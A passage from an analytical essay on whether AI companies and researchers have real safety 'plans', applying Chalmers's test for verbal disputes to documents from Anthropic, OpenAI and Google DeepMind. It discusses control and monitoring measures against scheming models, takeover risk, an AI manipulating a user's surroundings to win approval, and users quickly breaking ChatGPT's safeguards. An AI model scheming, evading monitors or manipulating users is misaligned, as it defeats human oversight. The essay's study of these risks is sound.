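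By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the institute's report, all three made their support conditional on other well-resourced companies, including those in China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None had said what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

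## Researchers' own labels: agenda, playbook, checklist

Holden Karnofsky (2023), who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes that he sometimes hears people ask what the plan is for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He responds in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, calling his answer a "playbook" rather than a plan.

### Playbook

To Karnofsky, "plan" suggests that people will almost certainly fail unless they reach several goals they wouldn't reach by default. His example is starting a company. Nobody ends up with a company by doing nothing, and a founder can list the things that have to happen. He doesn't think avoiding an AI takeover is like this. He gives the world a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding one even if the field working on the risk stops growing and has no surprising insights, though he adds that this isn't good enough.

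A playbook is a set of plays that might each improve the odds. People can try several and do more of what works. Karnofsky lists four: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He prefers interventions that help a little if they succeed a little, and that still help if everyone neglects the others. After drafting the post, he learned that other people had already been distinguishing a "playbook" from a "plan" in private documents.

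To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a plan has four necessary steps, each with an independent 70% chance of success. The plan has about a 24% chance of working (0.7⁴), which falls to zero if anyone skips a step. Now suppose the world has a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe without any plays, and each of four plays removes a fifth of the remaining risk. All four raise the chance to about 80%, and any three still raise it to about 74%. Someone has to coordinate the four steps, but people can choose among the four plays by personal fit, as Karnofsky advises most of them to do.

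Karnofsky's distinction defines "plan" too narrowly, because people also plan for things that would probably turn out fine anyway. A hospital might save most of its patients in an outbreak without a plan, but if it wrote one, people would still call it a plan. His distinction reflects two views of AI risk, and he accepts that people who think the odds of a good outcome are very low will want "something more like a 'plan'".

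Karnofsky's four plays may be less separate than the word "playbook" implies. In his picture of success, someone first has to build safe AI at roughly human level, and then cautious developers have to stop others from deploying dangerous systems. The plays also depend on one another. A careful company with a lead of several months could use its AI for alignment research, but the lead is worth much less if a rival steals the model. Karnofsky concedes that even a big success in security probably wouldn't put the world in a good position by itself.

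One play could also do harm. Karnofsky calls helping AI companies the riskiest item on his list, and sees no failsafe way to decide how far to trust a company's leaders. (He discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

The playbook therefore suits a field better than it suits a frontier developer. A security specialist can pick one play and ignore the rest, but a developer has to decide whether to train its next model before its security is ready, so it needs to know what order to do things in. Karnofsky has also said that much of the case for planning in advance depends on the possibility that AI will move faster than anyone expects. If he is right, the choice between "plan" and "playbook" depends partly on a forecast of how fast AI will move.

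### Agenda

MIRI used "agenda" in the ordinary way when it subtitled its document on agent foundations "A Technical Research Agenda". In it, MIRI argues for starting early on problems in this area. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski later wrote the *Embedded Agency* series about many of these problems, and Garrabrant reportedly doesn't quite see that work as an agenda.

The MIRI staff member who reported this under Rob Bensinger's challenge also said that the institute went "all-in" on a group of research directions from 2017 to 2020, then gave up on them after concluding that they were progressing too slowly to offer significant hope. The staff member didn't say the questions themselves were bad.

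Researchers also use "agenda" loosely for any distinct line of safety work. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a survey from November 2023, uses the word this way in its title. Karnofsky does too when he suggests that the more work people have already done on an agenda, the easier it may be for AI systems to continue it.

A DeepMind paper from 2018 shows why the choice of word can matter. Jan Leike and his colleagues titled it *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction*, but the announcement on an alignment forum used the term "research agenda". A reader then raised a problem the paper didn't cover: people judge well only in fairly familiar circumstances, and a very capable AI might change a user's surroundings so much that the user's approval no longer meant anything. The reader asked whether this problem was part of the agenda or part of DeepMind's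 responsibility for safety in general.

A team member replied that DeepMind was thinking about the problem, but that it was outside the paper's research direction. The paper dealt with one AI agent and one user because the team considered that the hardest technical part. The reader accepted that starting with an easier version of the problem might make sense, but said the team should then make clear what success would leave unsolved, or people might think alignment was easier than it is.

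"Direction" was the safer word because readers can reasonably ask why a problem is missing from a published list, and a direction doesn't include such a list.

### Agendas judged as plans

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares goes through several researchers' proposals and asks how each would deal with what he considers the central difficulty, which is that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does. He thinks most of the proposals don't address it.

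Some of these "plans" were research agendas or single ideas, so calling them plans is generous. The test is still fair, and it doesn't require a date or a budget. If a team could answer every question on its agenda and leave AI as dangerous as before, it should want to know that now. But failing the test is a serious objection only to work that someone has offered as sufficient. A team working on one part of the problem can reply that it is relying on others for the rest, although somebody then has to check that others are doing that work.

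John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gave the bolder title *The Plan* to a 2021 overview of his research priorities and has kept it for later updates. The first step is to clear up basic confusions about what an agent is, and the next is to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. The first step would normally be called a research agenda, but the whole is a plan because Wentworth says what the answers are for.

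One researcher can call an agenda a plan more easily than a company can, because he decides what he works on and doesn't need colleagues to agree. But he controls only the first step, since building the AI would take many other people. He has also kept the same title, so readers can easily compare each version with the one before.

### Bowman's checklist

Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, gave an ambitious list of goals a modest label in *The Checklist* (2024). The list is his "current best guess at the major goals" that Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, must achieve for the development of broadly superhuman AI to go well. Bowman warns that nothing in it is a firm commitment by Anthropic, and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. The goals are meant to cover the main topics that will come up when Anthropic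 sets "our more detailed plans at each stage", so Bowman uses "plan" for something that comes after the checklist and contains more detail.

He divides the goals into three chapters. The dividing line is transformative AI, which roughly means AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely.

| Chapter | Goals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 19 | Keep up with the best models; secure them against theft; prepare to pause |
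| Making the AI systems do our homework | 6 | Find ways to align much more capable AI; test models constantly |
| Life after transformative AI | 0 | None, because Bowman hopes none will be left |

Bowman expects Anthropic to have made its most important decisions by the last chapter, and thinks any that remain should go to institutions with democratic legitimacy.

Pilots can tick "landing gear down" because they know how to lower the gear and check that it is down. A few of Bowman's goals are a little like that, such as preparing for the cost of withdrawing a model. Others are open research problems. By the end of the second chapter, developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" either alignment or a related problem that is almost as hard. Nobody knows how to do this or what evidence would justify ticking the box, so for goals like these the list can only serve as a reminder.

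One critic compared Bowman's three chapters to the underpants gnomes, cartoon characters whose business plan has only a question mark between collecting underpants and making a profit. This is a bit unfair, since Bowman lists six goals for the middle step, but he expects automated researchers to do most of the work on the hardest one.

Bowman also proposes a test for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which, unlike the checklist, is supposed to bind the company. He calls it the LeCun Test, presumably after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that AI poses an existential threat. The policy passes if another developer could adopt it and put someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI safety are mostly nonsense, and outsiders should still expect that developer to behave safely, or at least to fail publicly. The checklist would fail because a sceptic could declare most of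 its goals met, though Bowman never meant it to pass. The test would be useful for any document that a company calls a plan.

He is also wary of too much detail, because a company that writes a very specific policy early on may misjudge where the important work will be and commit itself to "needless costly busywork". The same worry made Anthropic sceptical of plans in 2023.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, replied that Bowman should have "a clear exit plan". He wanted a description of the situation Anthropic hoped to end up in and an argument that it would be acceptable, so that people could judge whether the earlier steps led there. He also pointed out that a government in a crisis might well use whatever plans people were writing now.

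Greenblatt read the checklist as ending with solving alignment perfectly and then handing things over to the government. He preferred to build AI that could replace the best human experts and be trusted even on questions people couldn't check. Those systems should then have at least three years to work out what to do before anyone had to build something much smarter. When another commenter asked how he would align even these systems, he admitted that "we don't have amazing proposals here" and that the main plan was to do a great deal of research with AI. Greenblatt is clearer than Bowman about where he wants to end up, but he leaves out much the same steps for getting there.

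*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on Bowman's site, describes what developers could do if time is short. They would give themselves many chances to catch misalignment in a model, and if they saw substantial warning signs, they would go back to an earlier step and try again. The hypothesis is that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that gets that far is very likely to be aligned. The essay calls this the "Bumpers approach", but it is more like a plan than the checklist was, because it includes a rule for going back and a stated hypothesis.

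### Hobbhahn's short timeline plan

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for secretly pursuing their own goals, thought lists like Bowman's were insufficient for the stakes, though he acknowledged that Bowman hadn't intended an extensive plan. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he argues that AI could plausibly be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and that models are becoming capable enough that "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible".

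He imagines a developer telling him that it will build AGI by 2027 and follow his plan, but won't accept a delay of more than three months. He thinks the developer must at least secure its models well enough to stop routine attacks by states, and ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not scheming successfully. Most of the post describes measures for this, such as keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable, monitoring what the model does, and using control methods that work even if it is scheming. He compares the result to adding brakes to a car without yet considering airbags or seatbelts.

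Hobbhahn calls the post "low-effort" and more an encouragement to write a better plan than a good plan in itself. He wants a better version to contain:

- **Assumptions.** Where the risk comes from, how large it is, how much the company will spend on safety and how much risk it is willing to take.
- **Defences that fail differently.** Evidence that when one protection misses something, another is likely to catch it.
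- **Consistency.** Measures that fit the assumptions about what the company will accept.
- **Detail.** Each section of his post, he thinks, could be a 50-page report of its own.

The item on risk is the most demanding, because a company could list all its protections without admitting how likely it thinks a disaster is. Hobbhahn wants a company's leaders to tell staff if they accept much more risk than the average employee would. He also wants outside experts to see the plan, under confidentiality agreements if necessary, and the public to get a fairly detailed version.

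His own draft shows how writing a plan down can expose conflicts between its assumptions, as Yudkowsky and Soares had expected. He wants developers to keep a model's reasoning readable even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses, and to pay up to five times as much when the stakes are high. But he notices that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not pay these extra costs either.

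Hobbhahn also writes that any plan without his first layer of measures "would very likely yield catastrophically bad results". This is close to what Karnofsky thinks the word "plan" implies. A commenter objected that a developer could skip one of the measures and still get a good outcome, even if only by luck. Hobbhahn agreed and said he meant that the risk would clearly be higher than he, or humanity, should accept. With that correction, his measures look more like Karnofsky's plays, since each reduces the risk but no single one is necessary. He could still call them a plan, because he ranks them and says who should carry them out.

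### Answers to Hobbhahn

Several replies asked for something Hobbhahn had left out. One commenter thought he had assumed governments wouldn't react in time, and suggested calling it a short timelines plan "assuming that governments do not get involved". A different plan could rely on governments and would start with demonstrations of dangerous capabilities and emergency preparations. Another researcher wanted plans like this to state a high-level strategy, and proposed one in which developers would build nothing vastly more capable than people, use the AI they already had to speed up work on governance, and push governments and companies to enforce the limit.

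Later that month, Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* discussed planning for Magma, a fictional developer within a few months of the frontier. It describes where Magma might eventually end up before describing what Magma should do, because the possible outcomes affect what to plan for. This addresses Greenblatt's complaint about exits. But because Magma is fictional, the text doesn't show what a real company intends. Hobbhahn had also suggested a prize for the best plan, and in July 2025 someone announced a *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans* on LessWrong, in a post that links to his.

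The most detailed later plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario for governments published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its *AI 2040* announcement, the group says it chose the name "because it's a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of it, describes the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They let AI improve under a shared limit until it matches the best human experts, then stop there for years to work on alignment.

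The scenario has a goal, ordered steps and dates. It also includes a reason not to wait too long, because a country that hid the remaining 1.5% of chips might develop dangerous AI of its own after a decade or more. That makes it much closer to a full plan than anything by Karnofsky, Bowman or Hobbhahn. Alexander thinks nobody else has a plan, and he wants people to ask whether any other proposal leads somewhere at least as good. He also calls the scenario a "wish list", which is also fair because it assumes that the American government makes only good decisions.

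Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether it was enough. One, who had worked on the project, said it was the best plan anyone had written up in such detail, though not the best he had seen. Another, who admitted he had only skimmed it, took it to mean that governments and the public would watch the AI companies closely and pressure them, which was "not much of a plan in my eyes". He put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control at 98% if the companies keep advancing roughly as they have. He therefore wanted a plan to stop the research, and more detail about how to supervise it wouldn't have changed his mind.

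## Which disagreements are only about words

The reader who called *AI 2040* "not much of a plan" wanted AI companies to stop their research, so a different title for the scenario would hardly have satisfied him. Other disputes over the word "plan" might end once both sides said what they meant by it. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a test for telling these two kinds of dispute apart.

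Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if people agree on the relevant facts and differ only about the words for describing them. In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, Cohnitz (2020) says that people should stop having a dispute if it is merely verbal.

The test, which Chalmers calls the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, and preferably any synonyms that both sides accept.
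2. Using the words that remain, look for a sentence that the two sides still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, argue about that sentence instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

Chalmers takes his best-known example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them, and two people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. If they stop using the words "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, because both accept that he passes to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west, and that he never gets behind it. But if one of them had thought the squirrel was asleep, they would have disagreed about whether the man got behind it, and no definition could have settled that.

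The second step needs a test for whether a leftover sentence is part of the original dispute. Roughly, it is if reasonable people who agreed on whether the sentence is true or false would then agree on the original question. Chalmers also allows for partly verbal disputes, in which people use a word differently and also disagree about the facts.

In AI safety, the ban on "plan" has to extend to "strategy", "agenda" and "roadmap", because the Future of Life Institute and others use them almost interchangeably with "plan". Some readers treat "approach" as another synonym, while others think a company that publishes an approach has deliberately avoided publishing a plan. Chalmers warns that people in a verbal dispute sometimes also disagree about which words are synonyms, so it is safest to ban "approach" as well.

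### "Useless" and "critically important"

In December 2022 Rob Bensinger, writing for Yudkowsky and Soares, called having a plan "critically important" for a company building AGI. Three months later Anthropic endorsed the saying that plans are "useless", which seems to be the opposite opinion.

Without the banned words, Anthropic is saying roughly that it chooses its next experiments but expects the results to change its mind, so nobody should take its current choices as a promise. Bensinger is saying roughly that a company building AGI should write down what it intends to do and what it assumes, so that people can spot contradictions and work out what else has to change when an assumption turns out to be wrong.

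Someone could easily accept both positions, because neither Anthropic nor Bensinger wants a company to follow a fixed sequence of steps whatever happens. They are also talking about different things, since Anthropic applies the saying to its research and Bensinger is concerned with the company as a whole.

One question remains after the ban, which is whether a company should publish its assumptions and the evidence that would make it change course. This question passes Chalmers's check for being part of the dispute. If both sides agreed that publishing these things was valuable, Bensinger would have little reason to object if Anthropic went on calling its research plans useless. If they agreed that it was pointless, he would lose his main argument for having a plan.

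Even here, the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, and mostly about practice. Anthropic published many of its assumptions, including that more computing power will probably keep improving AI. It was much vaguer about what evidence would move it from one of its three scenarios to another, but it never argues that a company should keep such evidence to itself, and it says that one of its top priorities is finding out which scenario it is in.

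### Does OpenAI have a plan?

Bensinger wrote that OpenAI "has a plan", and many readers agreed. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* likewise says that OpenAI had released "its plan for alignment". But one critic wrote under Bensinger's challenge that "The plan is not a plan at all!" and preferred the term "meta-plan".

That sentence contradicts itself unless "plan" has two meanings in it, which it probably does. The first "plan" refers to what OpenAI had published, and the second to something with the missing steps filled in.

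For disputes like this one, Chalmers recommends a version of the test that he calls the subscript gambit. The two sides replace the disputed word with two numbered words, one for each meaning, and check whether they still disagree. Here, a *plan₁* is a plan in the minimal sense, and a *plan₂* also has ordered steps, measures and contingencies.

Bensinger and the critic were applying different standards to the same text. Bensinger says that OpenAI has a plan₁ and never claims that it has a plan₂. The critic denies that it has a plan₂ but mostly grants that it has a plan₁, though they wanted OpenAI to state some assumptions that it had only implied. The two don't disagree much about what is missing either. The critic pointed out that OpenAI hadn't explained what it would do with an aligned AGI, and asked whether it would sell access to the system or offer it to governments as an adviser. Nothing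 in Bensinger's post suggests that OpenAI had answered this.

Even people who agree on what "plan" means could disagree about whether OpenAI's leaders intended to do what the post described. This is a factual question, which OpenAI could have settled in a sentence. Bensinger took the post to represent the organisation's position, while the critic thought it probably represented only the alignment team's.

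If we attribute a disagreement to different standards, we may also miss a question of fact. In the comments on *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, Søren Elverlin and another participant argued about the launch of ChatGPT, whose safeguards users had broken within about a day. Elverlin had written that the launch didn't seem to have gone as OpenAI expected. The other participant thought OpenAI might have wanted people to try to break the safeguards, because their attempts gave it data for improving them.

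Elverlin suggested that the two participants were holding OpenAI to different standards. In Elverlin's view, adding a feedback button to the product showed competence in an ordinary company but was the minimum to expect from one capable of solving alignment. The other participant replied that whether the launch had gone as expected was a factual question, whatever the standard. Elverlin agreed, and added that OpenAI could easily have helped answer it.

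A dispute over the same words can also be verbal in one argument and factual in another, because the result of Chalmers's test depends on who is arguing. When Yudkowsky said in 2022 that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, he meant that they didn't even have a secret one. An internal memo containing a plan could have proved him wrong, if the company had adopted it. David Krueger said in 2024 that AI companies had "no strategy" to prevent AI from ending humanity. A memo would hardly have changed his mind, because he would presumably have wanted to know whether the strategy in it would work.

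Chalmers points out that agreement, like disagreement, can be merely verbal, when people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. Yudkowsky and Krueger may agree about a great deal, but some of their apparent agreement could be of this kind. A count of the experts who say that AI companies have no plan may combine several different complaints.

### "No credible plan" for superintelligence

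The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI safety index found that no company "has demonstrated a credible plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control", as The Independent reported. That April, Shah and colleagues left "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work.

Banning "plan" doesn't fully resolve the dispute here, because "credible" is also ambiguous. When the remaining dispute might also be verbal, Chalmers suggests repeating the procedure and banning the next word. A reviewer who doesn't find a plan credible might mean that it is too sketchy to assess, that it wouldn't work, or that the company wouldn't carry it out when doing so became expensive. A longer document could address only the first complaint.

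Once both words are removed, the institute's claim about superintelligence is compatible with Shah and colleagues' claim. The institute claims that Google DeepMind has not explained, in a way the institute's reviewers believe, how it would keep control of AI far more capable than people. Shah and colleagues claim that they have described how they would prevent severe harm from AI that matches roughly the top 1% of skilled adults, and that they will deal with the new problems of superintelligence later.

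Google DeepMind's paper omits less than it may seem to. It covers supervising AI that is better than its human overseers at the task in question, and some aspects of AI improving itself.

The two sides also agree about some of what the companies have done. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits companies for interpretability research, for monitoring the written reasoning of models, and for provisions against loss of control. Its summary gives Google DeepMind a C for its safety frameworks and a D for existential safety. So the reviewers gave the company's written safety rules a middling grade but still thought it was badly prepared for the most serious risks.

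The remaining disagreement is about whether it was wrong to leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later. Shah and colleagues rely on their continuity assumption to keep these risks from surprising the company, though they accept that covering future developments exhaustively would be "even stronger". The institute wants companies to address superintelligence now. This part of the dispute is not verbal, because people could argue about it without using the word "plan".

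The institute's complaint about misuse is a separate case, because Google DeepMind's paper does set out a strategy for misuse. If the reviewers still aren't convinced, they must doubt that the protections are good enough or that the company has shown they are, and only evidence about the protections could answer those doubts.

### Four documents, three standards

The table compares the four main developer documents with the minimal sense of "plan" (intentions and assumptions), the S.M.A.R.T. criteria that Elverlin applied to OpenAI, and the full sense, which extends to the safe handling of superintelligence. An asterisk marks a verdict that a careful reader could dispute.

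| Document | Minimal sense | S.M.A.R.T. criteria | Full sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 post | Yes*: it states an intention and several assumptions | No: it has no dates and no measure of alignment | No: it has no budget and no fallback if the method fails |
| Anthropic's 2023 core views | Yes: it gives Anthropic a role in each of three scenarios | No: it has no measure that separates the scenarios | No: it has branches, but no dates or budget |
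| DeepMind's 2023 slides | Partly*: they give one team's intentions and hopes | No: they are a high-level outline | No: the presenters say they are not a complete plan |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 paper | Yes: it pairs its assumptions with their implications | Partly*: it has measurable thresholds for misuse, but no dates | No: it has no budget and leaves out novel risks from superintelligence |

Both answers with asterisks in the minimal column depend on whose intentions count. OpenAI published its post under the company's name, so "yes" is the natural reading, but it would be wrong if the critic was right that only the alignment team endorsed the text. For DeepMind's slides, "partly" could become "yes" if a team counts as an organisation, or "no" if the question is what DeepMind intends as a company.

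The asterisk on the 2025 paper raises the question of whether a plan needs dates. For misuse, Google DeepMind sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and ties them to scores on particular tests, so it can prepare protections according to forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold. The hospital in the earlier example also uses a threshold instead of a date, since it cancels operations after the tenth confirmed case. A strict reader would say that Google DeepMind's approach isn't time-bound, but nobody would call the hospital's rule vague. "Partly" still seems right for the paper as a whole, because its work on misalignment has no comparable scores.

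A document without dates or measures fails the S.M.A.R.T. checklist whether or not its goals are achievable and relevant. The verdicts don't rely on those two criteria because people's answers to them depend on what they expect from AI.

The table also shows that the word "plan" alone is little help in comparing companies. None of the four documents counts as a plan in the full sense, and nearly all do in the minimal sense, so saying that a company has or lacks a plan doesn't show which is better prepared. The reasons given in the cells are more useful for that comparison than the verdicts.

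Chalmers suggests that people ask what job they want something to do instead of what it really is. That is good advice for choosing a column. A researcher who wants to find contradictions in a company's thinking needs only a plan in the minimal sense. A government that wants to know when a company would stop training a model needs at least a trigger it can check. If the government also has to prepare for superintelligence, none of these four documents will be enough.

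### When the word itself matters

Chalmers accepts that word choice can matter even when a question is verbal. He says that whether an act counts as torture may be a verbal question in one sense, but that calling it torture can change people's attitude to it. The word "plan" has a similar but milder effect. People who hear that a company has a plan tend to assume that it has thought ahead, and they suspect negligence if they hear that it has none.

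The headline of *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* (Davies, 2025) says that no technology firm has a "superintelligence safety plan", but the opening sentence says only that the companies don't have "credible plans" to prevent catastrophic risks. Someone who reads just the headline might conclude that nobody at these companies has written anything about the problem. Distinguishing two senses of "plan" wouldn't correct that impression, because most of the headline's readers will never see the distinction.

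Companies can also gain credit from a word, as Google DeepMind may from "vital roadmap". Critics who object to such a label may be objecting to that credit. If so, banning the word would leave part of their complaint unanswered.

The meaning of a word also matters when someone has used it in a promise. Chalmers mentions the Monty Python sketch in which a man pays for an argument and protests that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument. Similarly, AI companies agreed to follow what Anthropic calls "safety and security plans". If one of them published a page of general principles, whether it had kept its promise would depend on the verbal question of whether that page counted as a plan.

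The test can also fail when a language has no other words for a concept. If "good" were the only moral term in English, banning it would leave people unable to state a moral disagreement they still had. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and arise only with very basic concepts. The argument about whether Google DeepMind *should* have covered the novel risks of superintelligence comes close to being one. People can replace "should" with "has a duty to" or "would be wrong not to", but neither phrase is any simpler. Their inability to restate the disagreement further doesn't make it verbal.

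A more practical danger is that whoever restates the two claims may make them sound more compatible than they are. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who dismisses a philosophical debate as merely verbal bears a "heavy burden of proof", because philosophers usually choose their words with care. The burden is lighter for a forum comment. The critic who wrote "The plan is not a plan at all!" described the whole comment as a reaction of about two hours, so it is easy to believe that they used "plan" in two senses without saying so. Google DeepMind's paper has 30 authors and 145 pages, so anyone who claims that they and the institute's reviewers merely misunderstood each other should have to provide evidence.

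## What the two sides still disagree about

The dispute over whether Google DeepMind should already have covered the novel risks of superintelligence is about scope, or how far ahead a company has to look. Three other disputes also survive once everyone has said what they mean by "plan":

- **Ownership:** whether a document written by a safety team binds the company's leaders.
- **Foresight:** whether anyone can usefully fix steps before the systems exist.
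- **Commitment:** whether publishing dates, budgets and conditions for stopping changes what a developer does.

Much of the evidence comes from two cases. In 2023, OpenAI promised a safety team resources and set it a deadline, then disbanded the team within a year. In 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause and began publishing dated goals.

### OpenAI's 20%

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever announced a new OpenAI team to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. As in OpenAI's 2022 approach, AI would do much of the research. A footnote defines success as evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem is solved.

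OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over the whole four years. This amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and later had 400, the promised 20 units would be 5% of the total.

By the following May, Sutskever and Leike had both left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20%, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for more than its quarterly budget. Kahn relied on half a dozen anonymous sources, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which supports the sources' account.

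One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the second schedule, OpenAI couldn't yet have broken its promise in May 2024, because most of the computing power wasn't due until 2026 or 2027. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to "solving the problem", and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company toward the 20%. Because the promise was so unclear, the team would have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken it when executives turned down its requests.

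### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped that pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

The new policy has a table with two columns of precautions. One, headed "our plan as a company", lists what Anthropic expects to do whatever its competitors do. The other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry column is more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps this wording.

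Anthropic promises to delay an inadequately protected model while it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if its precautions are weaker than those of its close competitors and all of those competitors can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Both promises apply only to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

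The 2026 policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress in public. It also says it will try not to make goals less ambitious just because it can't meet them. Anthropic (2026) logs every change to the roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording. The table compares four of Anthropic's February goals with what had happened by 19 October.

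| Goal | Original date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Launch experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Launched by 2 April; Anthropic later moved a stage of one project from May to September |
| Check that the AI model Claude follows its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; Anthropic retired the goal without replacing it |
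| Match outside testers at finding ways round its safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |

The roadmap therefore binds Anthropic only loosely. If the company misses a goal, it has to say so in its next risk report, but it hasn't made training or releasing a model conditional on meeting the goals.

The retired goal matters most for the dispute over plans because it was the roadmap's goal for alignment. Anthropic had kept Claude's published principles up to date and assessed its models against them, but it had tested its own arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it intended. It also stopped routinely reviewing samples of training data because the reviews found nothing that existing checks had missed. Anthropic says it is considering which alignment goals would be most effective. Meanwhile, it thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams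 as soon as early 2027.

### How far ahead should a company look?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said companies acknowledge the great risks of superintelligence but "continue racing to build it", according to Axios. A company seems to owe other people an account of how it will control anything dangerous it intends to build. The best practical reason to ask for that account now is that some protections take a long time to put in place.

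Anthropic's security work is an example. One way to stop attackers from stealing or altering a model is to keep it on networks with no connection to the outside world. In May 2026 Anthropic said that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that this would be feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some of its systems in isolated environments soon. Isolating a model is more like arranging the visa in Bratman's example than finding a cab to the airport, so a company that prepares only for its next model could easily start too late.

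Developers can counter that nobody knows what a superintelligence will be like, and that researchers learn more from systems they can test. When Leike resigned, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more effort into models under development than into theoretical methods for future ones.

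OpenAI has also made the opposite argument. In 2023 it explained that it was aiming at superintelligence, a harder target than AGI, because it was so unsure how fast AI would develop. The team's fate doesn't show that this was a mistake. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

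The two sides could narrow this dispute by listing the protections a superintelligence would require and estimating how long each would take. If one protection takes five years and the company expects superintelligence in three, preparing only for the next model isn't enough. But if most of the protections depend on tools that only later models can provide, an early start would achieve less. The estimates would be rough, and people who expect fast progress would still want to begin sooner, but the two sides would at least be arguing about particular protections.

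### Who has to agree?

People once asked whether OpenAI's leaders had endorsed its alignment team's 2022 post. There was less doubt that they endorsed Superalignment, because OpenAI announced it under the company's name and Sutskever was on the board.

Even so, the executives who controlled the computing power didn't treat the announcement as binding. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team that OpenAI had turned down its requests for computing power, and other executives helped make the decisions. Most of the sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman then returned as chief executive, though one said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Several thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for more.

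This supports critics who say a company logo on a document is not enough. If executives can withhold the resources, readers need to know whether those executives agreed to provide them.

The best argument for publishing documents without executive approval is that researchers can publish earlier and more candidly. Krakovna and Shah might never have published their slides if DeepMind's leaders had needed to approve every sentence. Executives also have to consider things a safety team may not know about, and they answer to the board for the outcome. These are reasons to publish such a document as research, but not to read it as a statement of what the company intends to do.

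The available evidence doesn't show that a safety team has the final say at any of the three companies:

- **Anthropic:** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether development can continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve if the case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose.
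- **OpenAI:** The Future of Life Institute says leaders can override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and wants OpenAI to remove this power.
- **Google DeepMind:** The institute says it is unclear which internal body could halt deployment independently of the executives.

Companies could settle much of this by publishing who approved each document, who controls its budget and who can overrule whom. Outsiders would learn even more from a record of past disagreements, such as a case where a safety group told executives not to release a model and they complied.

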